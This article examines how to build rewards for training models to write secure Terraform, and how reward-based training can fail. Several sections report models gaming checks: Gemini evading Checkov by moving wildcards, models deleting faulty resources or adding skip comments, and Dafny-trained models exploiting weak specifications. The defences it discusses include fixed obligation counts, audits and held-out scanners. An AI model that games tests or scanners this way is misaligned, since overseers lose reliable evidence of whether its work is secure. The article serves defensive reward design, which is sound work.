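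In their account, nine of Gemini's ten cases work the same way. A permissions policy contains the wildcard `*`, which lets a program act on every resource of a certain kind. Checkov looks for the wildcard in one position. The model splits the policy into two statements and moves the wildcard somewhere Checkov doesn't look. Checkov then stops reporting the problem, but the program still has the same permissions.

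This could certainly happen. However, there are strong reasons to doubt that it is what happened here.

All nine cases involve `CKV2_AWS_11`, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against wildcards in permissions policies. But Checkov's own index lists it as "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs," a rule about recording traffic on private AWS networks (VPCs). The wildcard rules are `CKV_AWS_355` and `CKV_AWS_356`. *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, a page from Checkov's maintainer, Palo Alto Networks, describes a rule with the matching number, `APPSEC2_AWS_11`, which is also about missing traffic logs and has low severity.

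The paper's description of the rule is wrong. This doesn't look like a single typo, because the same number and description appear together in the results, the permissions analysis and the glossary. If the findings were about traffic logs, the team judged nine repairs against the wrong goal. If they were about wildcards, the paper gives the wrong identifier throughout, and readers can't tell which rule the model got around.

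The usual repair for missing flow logs may partly explain this. It adds a flow log and a role, a set of permissions that lets AWS write the logs. If Gemini wrote a wildcard into that role's policy, the repaired files would contain wildcards and some new Checkov findings, as the team reports. But this wouldn't explain the wildcards their table lists in the files before the repair.

Other details don't fit together:

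- Alsaid and colleagues write that the ten repairs passed all five layers. They also report that nine of the ten introduced a new Checkov finding. A file with a Checkov finding fails the second layer, so at most one of the ten could have passed everything.
- They report that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight introduced new findings. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of repairs.
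- None of the 31 real-world repairs that they judged under scaffolding was deceptive. The number 31 is exactly the difference between 45 and 14, so these are probably the additional files that scaffolding made it possible to plan. In that case, the rate for all the real-world files is 10 out of 45, or 22%, rather than 71%.

The ten cases are therefore weak evidence. The experiment is more useful for its evidence about planning environments and for the idea of having people check repairs that a scanner has approved.

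### What happened when models trained on program verifiers

No known training run has rewarded a scanner's score, so there are no reports of a model learning these tricks on Terraform. Researchers have seen similar behaviour with program verifiers, which try to prove that code meets a written specification. A verifier is far more rigorous than a scanner because it covers every possible input, but it still checks only what the specification requires.

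*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes this problem in Dafny. In the first experiments, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a sorting specification that requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain every input item.

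A new training run that left out tasks with weak specifications raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. This run also let the model revise its work over several turns, so the difference between the earlier 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from cheating. The improvement is still encouraging because it suggests that the same kind of training can teach something useful when the specifications are better.

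An intent policy is also a specification, and it can have the same gaps. A policy that only requires every database to be private will accept a plan with no databases, which is the Terraform equivalent of the empty list. Filtering would probably help here too. A developer could discard any policy that accepts an empty configuration or a reference configuration with something important missing.

#### Fixing the list of checks in advance

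Even with better specifications, a model can alter the specification or tell the verifier to assume what the verifier was supposed to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward designed to prevent both.

A verifier breaks a specification into many small facts to prove, called *proof obligations*. For example, one might be that a program never reads past the end of a list. The reward gives partial credit for the weighted share of obligations that the program meets. Ma and colleagues count the required obligations before the model starts and use that count for every attempt. Otherwise, a model could get credit for adding and proving trivial statements, such as "true is true".

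A separate audit then checks for cheating, and its result outweighs the verifier's:

```
score = share of required obligations met (0 to 1)
        − 1 if the model changed the specification
        − 3 if the model assumed something it had to prove
        + 2 if everything verifies and the audit finds no cheating
```

A complete, honest proof scores at least 2, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model weakened the specification scores between −1 and 0. A program that relies on a forbidden assumption scores −2 or less, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. The model therefore always does better by making an honest attempt than by cheating in a way the audit can detect.

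On test programs that the model hadn't trained on, the share of fully verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%. This comparison supports giving partial credit, but it doesn't show how much the audit contributed.

The fixed count would also solve much of the problem with Checkov's pass share. Suppose the developer uses the original 30 checks for every attempt at the company's request, counts a missing check as a failure and ignores any new ones:

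| Attempt | Checks passed | Pass share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | +0.8 |
| Fixes three database failures | 23 of 30 | 76.7% | +10.8 |
| Adds harmless resources | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | +0.8 |
| Leaves out the database | 16 of 30 | 53.3% | −12.5 |

The ranking is now sensible. The repair comes first, the deletion comes last, and adding harmless resources gains nothing.

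Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult because a request in plain English allows many designs, whereas Ma and colleagues had a formal specification for each program. For example, a model could provide the company's database as an `aws_db_instance` or as an `aws_rds_cluster`, a group of database servers that work together. Checkov has a separate query-logging rule for each. If the list were based on a reference answer with an `aws_db_instance`, the cluster would count as a missing database. Someone would have to group the equivalent rules, which no published experiment has tried for Terraform.

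### Other defences for a Terraform reward

A program can check that the plan contains every resource the request needs before it uses the scan results. An intent policy includes this check. TerraFormer's results give it some support in infrastructure training, since they showed no sign that the model had learned to write too little.

The test should use the plan rather than the source file. If the model adds `count = 0` to a database block, a search of the source would still find the block, but the plan would show that Terraform won't create a database.

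*Ignoring suppressions that the model adds.* A skip comment is the closest thing in Terraform to an unproved assumption. The training program can delete these comments from the model's output before scanning it, which would cut the score for the last version in the earlier table from 100% to 67%. If the model is editing existing code, the program should keep any comments that the team had written. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction in their audit, which allows assumptions that the task's author wrote. The argument for doing this in Terraform is based on their work and on how Checkov counts results, since nobody has measured how often models would suppress findings if doing so raised their reward.

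If Checkov supplies the reward, the developer can keep a second scanner, such as Trivy, out of training and use it only to test the finished model. If the Checkov score rises while the Trivy score stays flat or falls, that would suggest the model is learning Checkov's quirks. TerraFormer used Checkov as the scanner kept out of training.

But a second scanner can't catch every trick. A missing database produces no failures in Trivy either, and well-configured but useless resources will probably pass both scanners. A second scanner works best against tricks that depend on exactly which places the first one checks, such as moving a wildcard. It also has to stay out of the reward, because once it contributes to the score, the model will learn to get around both scanners.

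#### Comparing a repair with the original

When the model repairs an existing configuration, the result can be compared with the original. *IaC-Guard-V* tests this approach on 50 faulty Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files. The files come from Checkov's test suite, and each involves a different rule.

A repair passes only if Checkov can parse the file, the targeted rule no longer fails, and no rule fails that didn't already fail in the original. The study also records how many lines changed, but a large rewrite doesn't count against the repair.

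In one example, Checkov found that a server's disks weren't encrypted, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the server's public internet address and left the disks unencrypted. The edit looks like a security improvement, so a busy reviewer might approve it. The second gate caught the mistake, and the model added encryption on its next attempt.

These are the shares of Terraform repairs that passed all three gates:

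| Model | One attempt, general request | One attempt, with the finding | Up to three attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The first column is a little unfair to the models, because the general request didn't identify the fault. A model could fix a different, real problem and still fail. This may be why only 17% of repairs for public exposure passed with the general request, compared with 94% after feedback.

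Giving the model the exact finding lowered its score. The study attributes this partly to the answer format, which required the model to put the whole file inside a JSON string. It also suggests that the model focused on one resource and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file.

With feedback, the three models cleared the targeted finding in 121 of 150 Terraform repairs. The third gate, which compares each repair with the original, rejected 6 of those 121 (about 5%), which a simpler test would have accepted. That's a modest gain, but worth one extra scan. The number could grow in training if models learned to clear targeted findings while making the rest of the configuration worse.

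The comparison can also reject good repairs. If the right fix is to add a backup bucket, Checkov will apply its rules to the new bucket too, and the bucket may fail some of them. Alsaid and colleagues report that 10 of the 23 good repairs to files with inserted faults introduced at least one new finding. Their paper's other problems make the exact number doubtful, but a strict ban on new findings would discourage some useful additions.

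It can also miss damage, because it compares the names of failed rules for the whole file. If one database was already unencrypted, it overlooks another that loses its encryption, as Agyekum and Santos's strict count does.

The larger problem is that two of the tricks described earlier would pass all three gates. Deleting the faulty resource clears the targeted finding and usually adds no new ones. A skip comment does the same, because the second gate only requires that the rule be absent from the list of failures. There is no sign that the models in *IaC-Guard-V* used either trick, but the study prompted the models rather than training them, so no reward encouraged them to. It also used Checkov for both the feedback and the final score, and did not have people check whether repairs preserved the original intent, leaving that for future work.

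A reward for repairs would therefore need to compare more than failed rules. The original configuration lists the resources that should normally survive, so a program can flag any that disappear from the plan. It also supplies a fixed list of checks, which is hard to write for a new request. For a check that applied to the database before the repair, the model should get credit only if the database is still there and the check passes without a new skip comment.

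## Can a tool tell intended public exposure from a mistake?

Comparing a repair with the original can show that the marketing bucket is still there, but not whether it should be public. That depends on what the company will store in it, which Terraform files rarely record.

### One configuration, two requests

Suppose the company makes two requests. It wants a bucket for its marketing website, and it wants a bucket for its customer records. For both, the model turns off the public access block with the two `false` lines and adds this policy:

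```
resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "files" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.files.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect    = "Allow"
      Principal = "*"
      Action    = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource  = "arn:aws:s3:::example-files/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

`Principal = "*"` means anyone, and `s3:GetObject` is permission to download a file. The website needs this policy if visitors load its pages directly from the bucket. For the customer records, the same policy causes a data breach as soon as the first file is uploaded.

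If a website meant to be public and an accidental breach have identical configurations, a program that reads only the configuration can't tell them apart. It has to approve both or reject both, and adding rules or making the program more sophisticated wouldn't help.

Real files usually contain hints about whether exposure is intended, such as the bucket name `example-marketing-site`. But the model picks the names, and training would make reassuring names more common if they raised the reward. A hint can also go out of date, for example if someone later sets up a weekly export from the customer database to the website's bucket and doesn't rename the bucket.

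Telling intended exposure from a mistake is mainly a problem for public read access. Hardly anyone wants strangers to overwrite their files, so a scanner can reject public write access and almost always be right. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino et al., 2018) describes a Los Angeles Times site that served visitors a hidden cryptocurrency miner because anyone could overwrite the files in its bucket.

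### What each reward encourages

Suppose a scanner gives 1 point if the bucket is private, and an intent policy gives 1 point if the bucket's access matches the request. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Scanner | Intent policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website bucket is public, as intended | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Website bucket is private, so visitors get an error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Customer records are public by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
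| Customer records are private, as intended | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the two scores produces a tie between the public and private buckets for the website, and with GRPO the model learns nothing from a tie about when to make a bucket public. On requests like the one for customer records, the private bucket scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the model only towards private buckets, and it would probably make website buckets private too.

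Scores based on the share of checks and rules passed can break the tie in either direction. In the earlier example with 30 Checkov checks, locking the website's bucket passes one more check, which adds about 3 percentage points. If it also breaks one of five policy rules, it loses 20 points, so the public bucket scores higher. But if a request asks only for the website's bucket, perhaps four checks apply. Locking the bucket then gains 25 points and still loses 20, so the locked bucket scores higher even though the website is broken.

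A developer who notices the broken websites might drop the scanner's rules about public access, which could lead the model to expose private data. Suppose a user requests "a bucket for the invoices our app generates" without mentioning access. If the intent policy doesn't cover access either, public and private buckets now score the same. The website requests reward public buckets and no other reward favors private ones, so the model may start to publish invoices.

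The policy can make this worse. TerraFormer's policies came from finished configurations, so if one of those had an open bucket, the policy could require public access that the user never asked for.

### A private bucket behind a public website

Some websites don't need a public bucket at all. A content delivery network such as CloudFront can fetch the pages from a private bucket and serve them to visitors. The public access block stays on, and the bucket's policy names CloudFront instead of everyone:

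```
Principal = { Service = "cloudfront.amazonaws.com" }
Condition = { StringEquals = {
  "AWS:SourceArn" = aws_cloudfront_distribution.site.arn
} }
```

The condition limits access to the company's own *distribution*, which is the CloudFront resource that serves the site.

For an ordinary company website, the scanner's advice to lock the bucket is better if the model also adds the CloudFront distribution. Visitors get an encrypted connection, which a bucket's own website address doesn't support, and nobody can bypass CloudFront to reach the files. The company then has more resources to manage and more scanner rules to satisfy, including the one about restricting visitors by country. An open bucket may be good enough for a two-day test page with nothing sensitive on it. A public dataset may also need an open bucket if its users download files with tools that connect directly to the storage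 service.

The intent policy from the TerraFormer example would reject this design, even though it is the better answer, because one of the policy's five rules requires that anyone can read the bucket. The company wants visitors to be able to read the pages, so the policy should accept any safe way of doing that.

Exposure through CloudFront is harder to check for than an open bucket. The bucket policy includes the distribution's identifier, which AWS assigns during apply, so the entire policy is unknown in the plan. The plan does show the public access block settings, and if all four are `true`, they prevent the policy from opening the bucket to everyone. But CloudFront would serve customer records the same way it serves web pages, and the bucket would still pass the scanner's test, because the exposure comes from the bucket and the distribution together.

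### How often are scanner findings wrong?

A *false positive* can mean that a scanner misread a file and reported a problem that isn't there, or that it read the file correctly and reported something the company wants. Checkov's report on the marketing bucket is the second kind, so the company has nothing to fix.

Some scanners often misread files. *MetaReflection* (2024) describes a rule in the scanner Terrascan that checks Azure networks by looking for a field with a particular name. Such rules depend on how the author wrote the file, so they can give false alarms and miss real problems. The researchers therefore checked for violations by hand. *Characterizing Static Analysis Alerts for Terraform Manifests*, by Hu, Bu and colleagues, cites an inspection of 2,764 files for Puppet, an older infrastructure tool, in which the scanner SLIC produced 1,560 false positives.

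A language model can remove some false alarms. *IntelliSA* (2026) applies fixed rules, then uses a language model to judge each match from the surrounding code. It scored 77–88% on F1, a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, for files written for Puppet and two similar tools. The surrounding code helps if the scanner misread something, but it can't show which of two buckets with identical code was meant to be public.

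#### What practitioners would fix

Hu and colleagues studied the second kind of false positive at a company that uses Terraform. Checkov produced 74 alerts on the company's code. One of the researchers checked them all and found no false positives, meaning that every alert matched something in the code.

They then asked ten of the company's engineers about five categories of alert. Nine were willing to fix alerts about logging, but five were unwilling to fix those about access permissions, and five were unwilling to fix those about copying buckets to another region. Two said they considered the alerts valuable but didn't have the authority to change the company's sign-in or replication arrangements.

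Checkov had no technical false positives, but half the engineers surveyed would not have acted on some kinds of alert. The survey was small, covered one company, and asked about categories rather than individual findings. None of the five categories was public storage, so the results don't show how often a public bucket is intentional.

The replication check accounted for 534 failures in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, so a reward based on Checkov would steadily push models to add a second bucket in another region, which half of these engineers wouldn't do. With the most detailed prompt, 69.4% of Claude's valid configurations passed Trivy but failed Checkov, which the study suggests may be acceptable outside production.

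An older survey found more agreement, though with a low response rate. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) reported 1,000 suspected weaknesses to the owners of code for two other infrastructure tools and got 94 responses. Owners who replied agreed with 82.7% of the findings for Ansible and 63.1% for Chef. They may differ from those who didn't reply, so these figures could be too high or too low.

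A high share of correct flags can mislead if most of the code is insecure anyway. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested this on ordinary programs written by models. In one comparison, 47.6–61.2% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5–58.0% of all the programs. The analysers had flagged most of the code, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a program was insecure. Terraform scanners may do better, but anyone who plans to use one as a reward should make the same comparison.

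#### When the user asked for the insecure setting

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 requests to 12 model configurations and scanned the results with the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS. Of the 100 requests, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. The first version of the paper described the requests as purely functional, and Shaw missed the mistake on review.

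A model that follows any of the 52 requests gets findings for doing what the user asked. These requests made up 43 of the 60 simple tasks (72%) and produced 73.2% of the findings on those tasks. On average, they led to about as many findings as the other simple requests, so their large share doesn't show that most findings came from following instructions. Each scan also covers settings that the user never mentioned, so the total number of findings is a poor guide to whether the model made a mistake or did what it was asked.

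Reading the requests doesn't always show whether public exposure was intended. Shaw sorted them with a fixed set of rules, an outside auditor used different rules, and the two agreed on only 75 of the 100 requests. Many of the disputed requests combined protection with exposure, such as private internal connections behind a public entry point.

### What exposed storage contains

In 2018, Continella and colleagues found 240,461 Amazon buckets by guessing names, crawling websites and searching records of internet addresses. Anyone could list the files in 34,145 of them (14.2%), and 27,492 contained files that anyone could read.

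The team avoided opening private files and judged the contents by file extension. They found database copies in 249 of the readable buckets and backup files in 169, but more than half of the files in the public buckets were `.jpg` images. Continella and colleagues point out that public reading isn't a problem if the bucket holds no sensitive data, and they built a checker for bucket owners that looks at file extensions as well as permissions. A training program can't check file extensions, because the bucket is empty until after apply.

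*Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) found 2.1 million buckets across Amazon, Google and Alibaba, of which about 173,000 let anyone list their files. (The paper gives this as 13%, but 173,000 is about 8% of 2.1 million.) File names suggested sensitive data in 10.6% of the public buckets. One belonged to a travel agency and held more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports.

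If those proportions are roughly right, a rule against public buckets would flag about eight buckets without suspicious file names for every one that has them. Some of those eight may still be public by mistake, and files with ordinary names can contain sensitive data.

The sample probably also understates the number of harmless public buckets, because both teams started from buckets whose files strangers can list. The website policy shown earlier lets visitors download a page but not list the bucket's contents, so a bucket with that policy would usually have counted as private.

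These figures also predate AWS's current default. An engineer now has to turn off the public access block deliberately, which makes accidental exposure less likely. A model can write the two `false` lines as boilerplate, so they are weaker evidence of intent in model-written code.

### The cost of each mistake

If the website's bucket is private by mistake, visitors get an error page. The company loses some business, but somebody will probably notice within hours, and the fix takes a few lines of code.

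Someone who makes a bucket public by mistake may not be warned until long after strangers find it. Cable and colleagues set up 35 vulnerable buckets on AWS and saw unsolicited traffic within 24 hours, but AWS took four months to warn them. Among owners of buckets where strangers had already left files, often to alert the owner, 46% kept uploading. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), which used decoy buckets with different kinds of names, also found that outsiders exploit unsecured data. Locking the bucket afterwards doesn't recover copies that outsiders have already made.

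Suppose a leak costs 1,000 units, a broken website costs 10, and stopping to ask the user costs 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice depends on the chance that the company wants the bucket to be public. The table gives the average cost of each choice:

| Chance that public access is intended | Make it public | Keep it private | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 0.5 | 1 |
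| 95% | 50 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 99.95% | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |

If the model can't check with the user, it should open the bucket only when the chance that the user wants it public is above 1,000 / 1,010, or about 99%. A request for a public website that visitors load directly from the bucket can meet that threshold, but a request for "a bucket for our files" can't, even if most people who write that want a public bucket.

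### The case for private by default

There is a strong argument for rewarding private buckets unless the request clearly requires public access, even though this rule will sometimes be wrong. It trains the model consistently, and its mistakes usually do less harm than wrongly exposing a bucket, because a user who wanted a public one can ask for it in the next message.

Models don't seem to be overly cautious either. Shaw also scanned 634 files written by people. Even with every request for something insecure excluded, all the model configurations had at least 2.4 times as many findings per resource as human-written files of similar size. But those findings cover far more than public access, and only 15 of Shaw's requests made no security demand, so the comparison can't establish how often a model makes a bucket public without being asked.

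The rule could be part of a reward like this:

```
request requires public reading:  ignore the scanner's finding about it,
                                  and let the intent policy score access
request forbids it or is silent:  a publicly readable bucket scores 0
```

With this version, the website's bucket can earn full marks and the invoices stay private. The second line is deliberately harsh so that a model can't make up for publishing the invoices by passing a few logging checks.

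Without the first line, the private default has no exceptions, and the model learns to refuse to build public websites. The reward therefore needs a reliable way to identify exceptions.

### Who can declare an exception?

Many companies label resources with tags, and a tag such as `data_classification = "public"` could tell a policy that exposure is fine. The person responsible for the data should choose the label, but tags are ordinary lines in the Terraform file, so the model can write one itself. If adding the tag makes a failing bucket pass, training will make the tag more common, whatever the bucket is for. The scoring program should instead read the classification from a separate file that the model can't change. Even a correct label can become wrong when someone puts new data in the bucket.

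#### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

A skip comment is the simplest way to declare an exception, but people use skip comments for several reasons. *Quieting the Static* (2023) studied suppressed warnings in ordinary code. Some suppressions covered test code, where the tool's assumptions didn't apply. Others marked *technical debt*, meaning real problems that the developers had put off fixing. A skip comment that marks technical debt doesn't show that anyone wanted the bucket to be public.

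A fuller exception could sit in a file outside the configuration:

```
{
  "bucket": "example-marketing-site",
  "allow": "public read",
  "reason": "Public marketing website",
  "owner": "web-team@example.com",
  "expires": "2027-03-31"
}
```

The web team would write the entry and a security team would approve it. Open Policy Agent can read the file containing the entry alongside the plan. The entry uses the bucket's real name because a model could easily reuse a Terraform label like `site` on another bucket. The entry allows only public reading, so public writing would still fail.

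The expiry date prompts someone to reconsider the exception, but a busy team may renew it without looking. If nobody renews it, a website that is meant to be public starts to fail the check. In training, the date could also make the same configuration earn a different reward in April than in March. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed date for the whole run.

#### Rules for one organisation

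A company's security team can also write general rules that fit the company better than Checkov's. For example, it might allow public buckets only in an AWS account reserved for public websites, so the web team doesn't have to request an exception for every new site. This rule fails when someone stores private data in that account, or when a legitimate public bucket has to be in a different one. A model trained on one company's rules may also learn habits that are wrong for another company.

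#### Asking the user

When a request is ambiguous, the model can ask the user whether strangers should be able to read the files. Users usually know what the bucket is for, but some will say yes because it sounds like the quickest way to get the site working. A better question describes the result, such as "Should anyone on the internet be able to download these invoices?"

Most of the rewards described so far would discourage the model from asking the question. Under TerraFormer's reward, a reply with a question and no valid Terraform scores 0, less than a valid configuration based on a guess. A developer who wants the model to ask would have to supply simulated answers and give credit for asking only when the answer could change the configuration. If every question earned credit, the model might ask about every bucket. In many cases, it could avoid the delay of asking by configuring a private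 bucket and explaining how to make it public.

#### Human reviewers

A person can judge cases that no rule anticipated, but experts don't always agree. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to rate a sample of requests, including on how realistic each was and how relevant it was as a test of security. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.391 for realism and 0.059 for relevance.

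Reviewers who know security may not know what the company plans to store, and the engineers in Hu and colleagues' survey didn't always have the authority to act on what they knew. For the marketing bucket, the most useful reviewer is the person responsible for the website's files. If that person's answer goes into the exceptions file, the training program can use it for every attempt at the request.

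## Which risks arise only from combinations of resources?

The person responsible for the website's files can approve the marketing bucket without checking any other resource. Other risks arise only from a combination of resources, so reviewing each resource separately won't find them.

Suppose the company changes its plans for the application server and now wants customers to use it over the web. The server also has an older job. Once a month, it downloads a copy of the database from a backup bucket to test that the copy still works. The model's configuration includes these blocks:

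```
resource "aws_instance" "app" {
  ami                         = "ami-abc123"
  instance_type               = "t2.micro"
  subnet_id                   = aws_subnet.app.id
  associate_public_ip_address = true
  vpc_security_group_ids      = [aws_security_group.app.id]
  iam_instance_profile        = aws_iam_instance_profile.app.name
}

resource "aws_route" "internet" {
  route_table_id         = aws_route_table.app.id
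  destination_cidr_block = "0.0.0.0/0"
  gateway_id             = aws_internet_gateway.main.id
}

resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "web" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.app.id
  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
  from_port         = 443
  to_port           = 443
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
}

resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "backups" {
  role   = aws_iam_role.app.id
  policy = jsonencode({
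    Version   = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-db-backups/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

Each part is reasonable on its own. The server needs a public address if customers connect to it directly. The route connects its subnet to the internet (`0.0.0.0/0` means every address), and any network with a public web server needs one. The firewall rule opens only port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The role gives programs on the server read access to the backups and no other permissions.

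Together, these four parts create a path from the internet to the company's records. If the application has a flaw that lets a visitor run commands on the server, that visitor can use the role to download every backup. The attacker never connects to the database, which stays private. Removing any one of the four parts would break this path.

### What each kind of check can find

A scanner rule that reads one block at a time might report the public address. But it would also report a web server with no permissions, so the finding doesn't show whether the backups are at risk. The backup bucket passes the usual checks because it is private and encrypted. AWS's default encryption doesn't help here, because AWS decrypts the files for any role that has permission to read them.

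A graph check can follow connections, for example from the server to its role and from the role to its policy. The last step, from the policy to the bucket, is harder because the policy names the bucket in plain text, so there is no Terraform reference to follow. As with any graph check, somebody would also have to write one for this particular chain.

Scanners can also misjudge connections between resources. GPT-5.4 got a low Trivy score with the most detailed prompt, which *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* attributes partly to links between encrypted logs and other resources that Trivy couldn't resolve. A reward based on such a scanner could penalize a model for a more careful design.

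A Rego rule can look for all four parts in the plan:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some server in input.resource_changes
  server.type == "aws_instance"
  server.change.after.associate_public_ip_address == true

  some route in input.resource_changes
  route.type == "aws_route"
  route.change.after.destination_cidr_block == "0.0.0.0/0"

  some port in input.resource_changes
  port.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
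  port.change.after.cidr_ipv4 == "0.0.0.0/0"

  some access in input.resource_changes
  access.type == "aws_iam_role_policy"
  regex.match("example-db-backups", access.change.after.policy)

  msg := sprintf("%s may expose the backups", [server.address])
}
```

This rule rejects the configuration above, but it also rejects some safe ones. If the company moved the backup test to a separate private server, the plan would still contain all four parts, and the rule would reject it even though no path connects them.

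A better rule would also require that the parts belong together, for example by comparing the server's `subnet_id` with the subnet that uses the route. But on an empty account, both identifiers are unknown until the company applies the configuration, so the rule would miss the risk until then.

A rule that works on the first plan has to compare references instead. The plan JSON has a `configuration` section that records which resources each argument refers to. If the role's policy referred to `aws_s3_bucket.backups.arn` instead of spelling out the bucket's name, a graph check could follow the link, but the whole policy would be unknown in the first plan, so the Rego rule would have no text to search.

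### Why a longer list of rules isn't enough

#### Permissions combine

A role's *effective permissions* are what it can actually do once AWS has combined all the policies that apply. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why this is hard to calculate. In their example, a role named Ace in account 111 tries to read a file from a bucket in account 222:

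| Ace's own policy | The bucket's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allows account 111 | Denied |
| Allows reading the bucket | None | Denied |
| Allows reading the bucket | Allows account 111 | Allowed |

Ace gets access in the last row because the bucket's owner trusts account 111, and account 111 passes that access on to Ace. The bucket's policy never mentions Ace, so a program that checked that policy alone would conclude that Ace has no access in both the first row and the last. A program therefore can't determine whether AWS allows a request by evaluating each policy separately and combining the answers with "and" or "or".

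The company's server and backup bucket are in the same account, so the role's policy is normally enough to grant access. But a policy on the bucket could deny the role access, and a denial overrides any permission. The company might also set limits for whole accounts (service control policies) or for a single role (permissions boundaries). *SkyEye* (2025) reports that current approaches struggle to evaluate all these layers together. Another team usually manages the account-wide limits, so the model's Terraform plan may not include them.

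#### Reachability depends on a path

Whether the internet can reach a server depends on the addresses, routes, gateways and firewall rules along the way, and no Terraform argument specifies the result. If the model removes the server's public address and puts a load balancer in front of it to forward visitors' requests, the Rego rule no longer fires, because it looks for a public address on the server. Visitors can still attack the application and use its role.

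#### One configuration may contain only half of the path

A source scan can miss a firewall rule defined in an external module. A plan includes that rule, but many companies keep the network and the applications in separate configurations, each with its own state file. The network plan then contains the route, and the application plan contains the server and role, so a check that requires the firewall rule, route, server and role together can't flag the risk in either plan.

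#### There are too many combinations

The AWS provider's 1,000 or more resource types form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four. Almost all of these combinations are meaningless, but if only one group of four in a million were dangerous, covering them would take about 41,000 rules. Checkov has around 750 rules of all kinds.

Each rule also needs testing. In *ControlsDSL*, Rungta, Schliep and colleagues write that cloud providers' own compliance rules are usually general-purpose programs, which are hard to test exhaustively. Their restricted rule language lets a program generate the test cases.

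### Does following connections find more flaws?

The best evidence comes from Ansible, a tool that sets up software on servers. *Control and Data Flow in Security Smell Detection for Infrastructure as Code* (Opdebeeck, Zerouali and De Roover, 2023) presents GASEL, a detector that works out which tasks would run, then traces each value through variables and files to the task that uses it. If one file sets `root_password` to a fixed password and another file uses that variable to set up a database, GASEL can trace the password from the first file to the second.

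They compared it with two simpler detectors, GLITCH and SLAC, on 243 real weaknesses. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of weaknesses that the detector finds. Four of the seven types show the range of results:

| Weakness | GASEL precision / recall | GLITCH precision / recall | SLAC precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without an integrity check | 96% / 93% | 50% / 33% | 75% / 44% |
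| Unencrypted web connection | 100% / 89% | 55% / 49% | 23% / 54% |
| Password or key written in the code | 45% / 91% | 56% / 82% | 33% / 82% |
| Server open to every address | 77% / 77% | 83% / 83% | 82% / 85% |

The gains are large for the first two types, but tracing values explains only part of them. Many of GASEL's new findings come from parsing Ansible's syntax more accurately. Opdebeeck and colleagues credit value tracing with finding 11 weaknesses that the other detectors missed and with avoiding some false alarms.

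GASEL did worst relative to the others on servers open to every address, the type closest to the company's problem. Its better graph didn't make up for simple mistakes. In five cases, it treated the private address `10.0.0.0` as `0.0.0.0` because the first string contains the second. It also missed addresses inside lists and reported some firewall rules that blocked traffic.

In a larger set of 972 repositories, 55.5% of the weaknesses GASEL found involved at least one variable, and 32.7% crossed from one file to another. A simpler detector can still find many of these, for example by flagging a variable named `password`. The recall figures are approximate because they leave out weaknesses all three detectors missed, and one person judged all the reports.

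The deeper analysis took just over two hours for the whole set, compared with 22 minutes for GLITCH and 8 for SLAC. It averaged about seven seconds per repository, but at least one took around 40 minutes, so a training program would need a time limit.

### Can a program discover the rules?

People don't have to write every rule by hand. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, a tool that discovers rules for Terraform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One of its rules is that a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region.

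Zodiac first searched about 6,000 Terraform projects from GitHub for patterns that fit 84 templates, such as "if these two resources are connected, these two settings match". This produced about 9,800 candidate rules. Statistical filters removed about 5,600 that had too many exceptions or looked like coincidences. GPT-4 filled in details that the projects didn't cover, such as how many network cards each size of machine can have.

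Zodiac then tests each candidate rule by deploying two nearly identical configurations on Azure, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. It accepts the rule if the first deployment succeeds and the second fails. Testing took up to three days and cost less than a dollar per test in cloud fees. Zodiac accepted 539 rules, but 29 later turned out to be false, leaving 510.

These rules revealed mistakes in 85 projects, about 2% of those checked, and in four official examples for Terraform's Azure provider. `terraform validate` rejected only about 12% of roughly 500 configurations that broke a Zodiac rule, usually for an unrelated reason.

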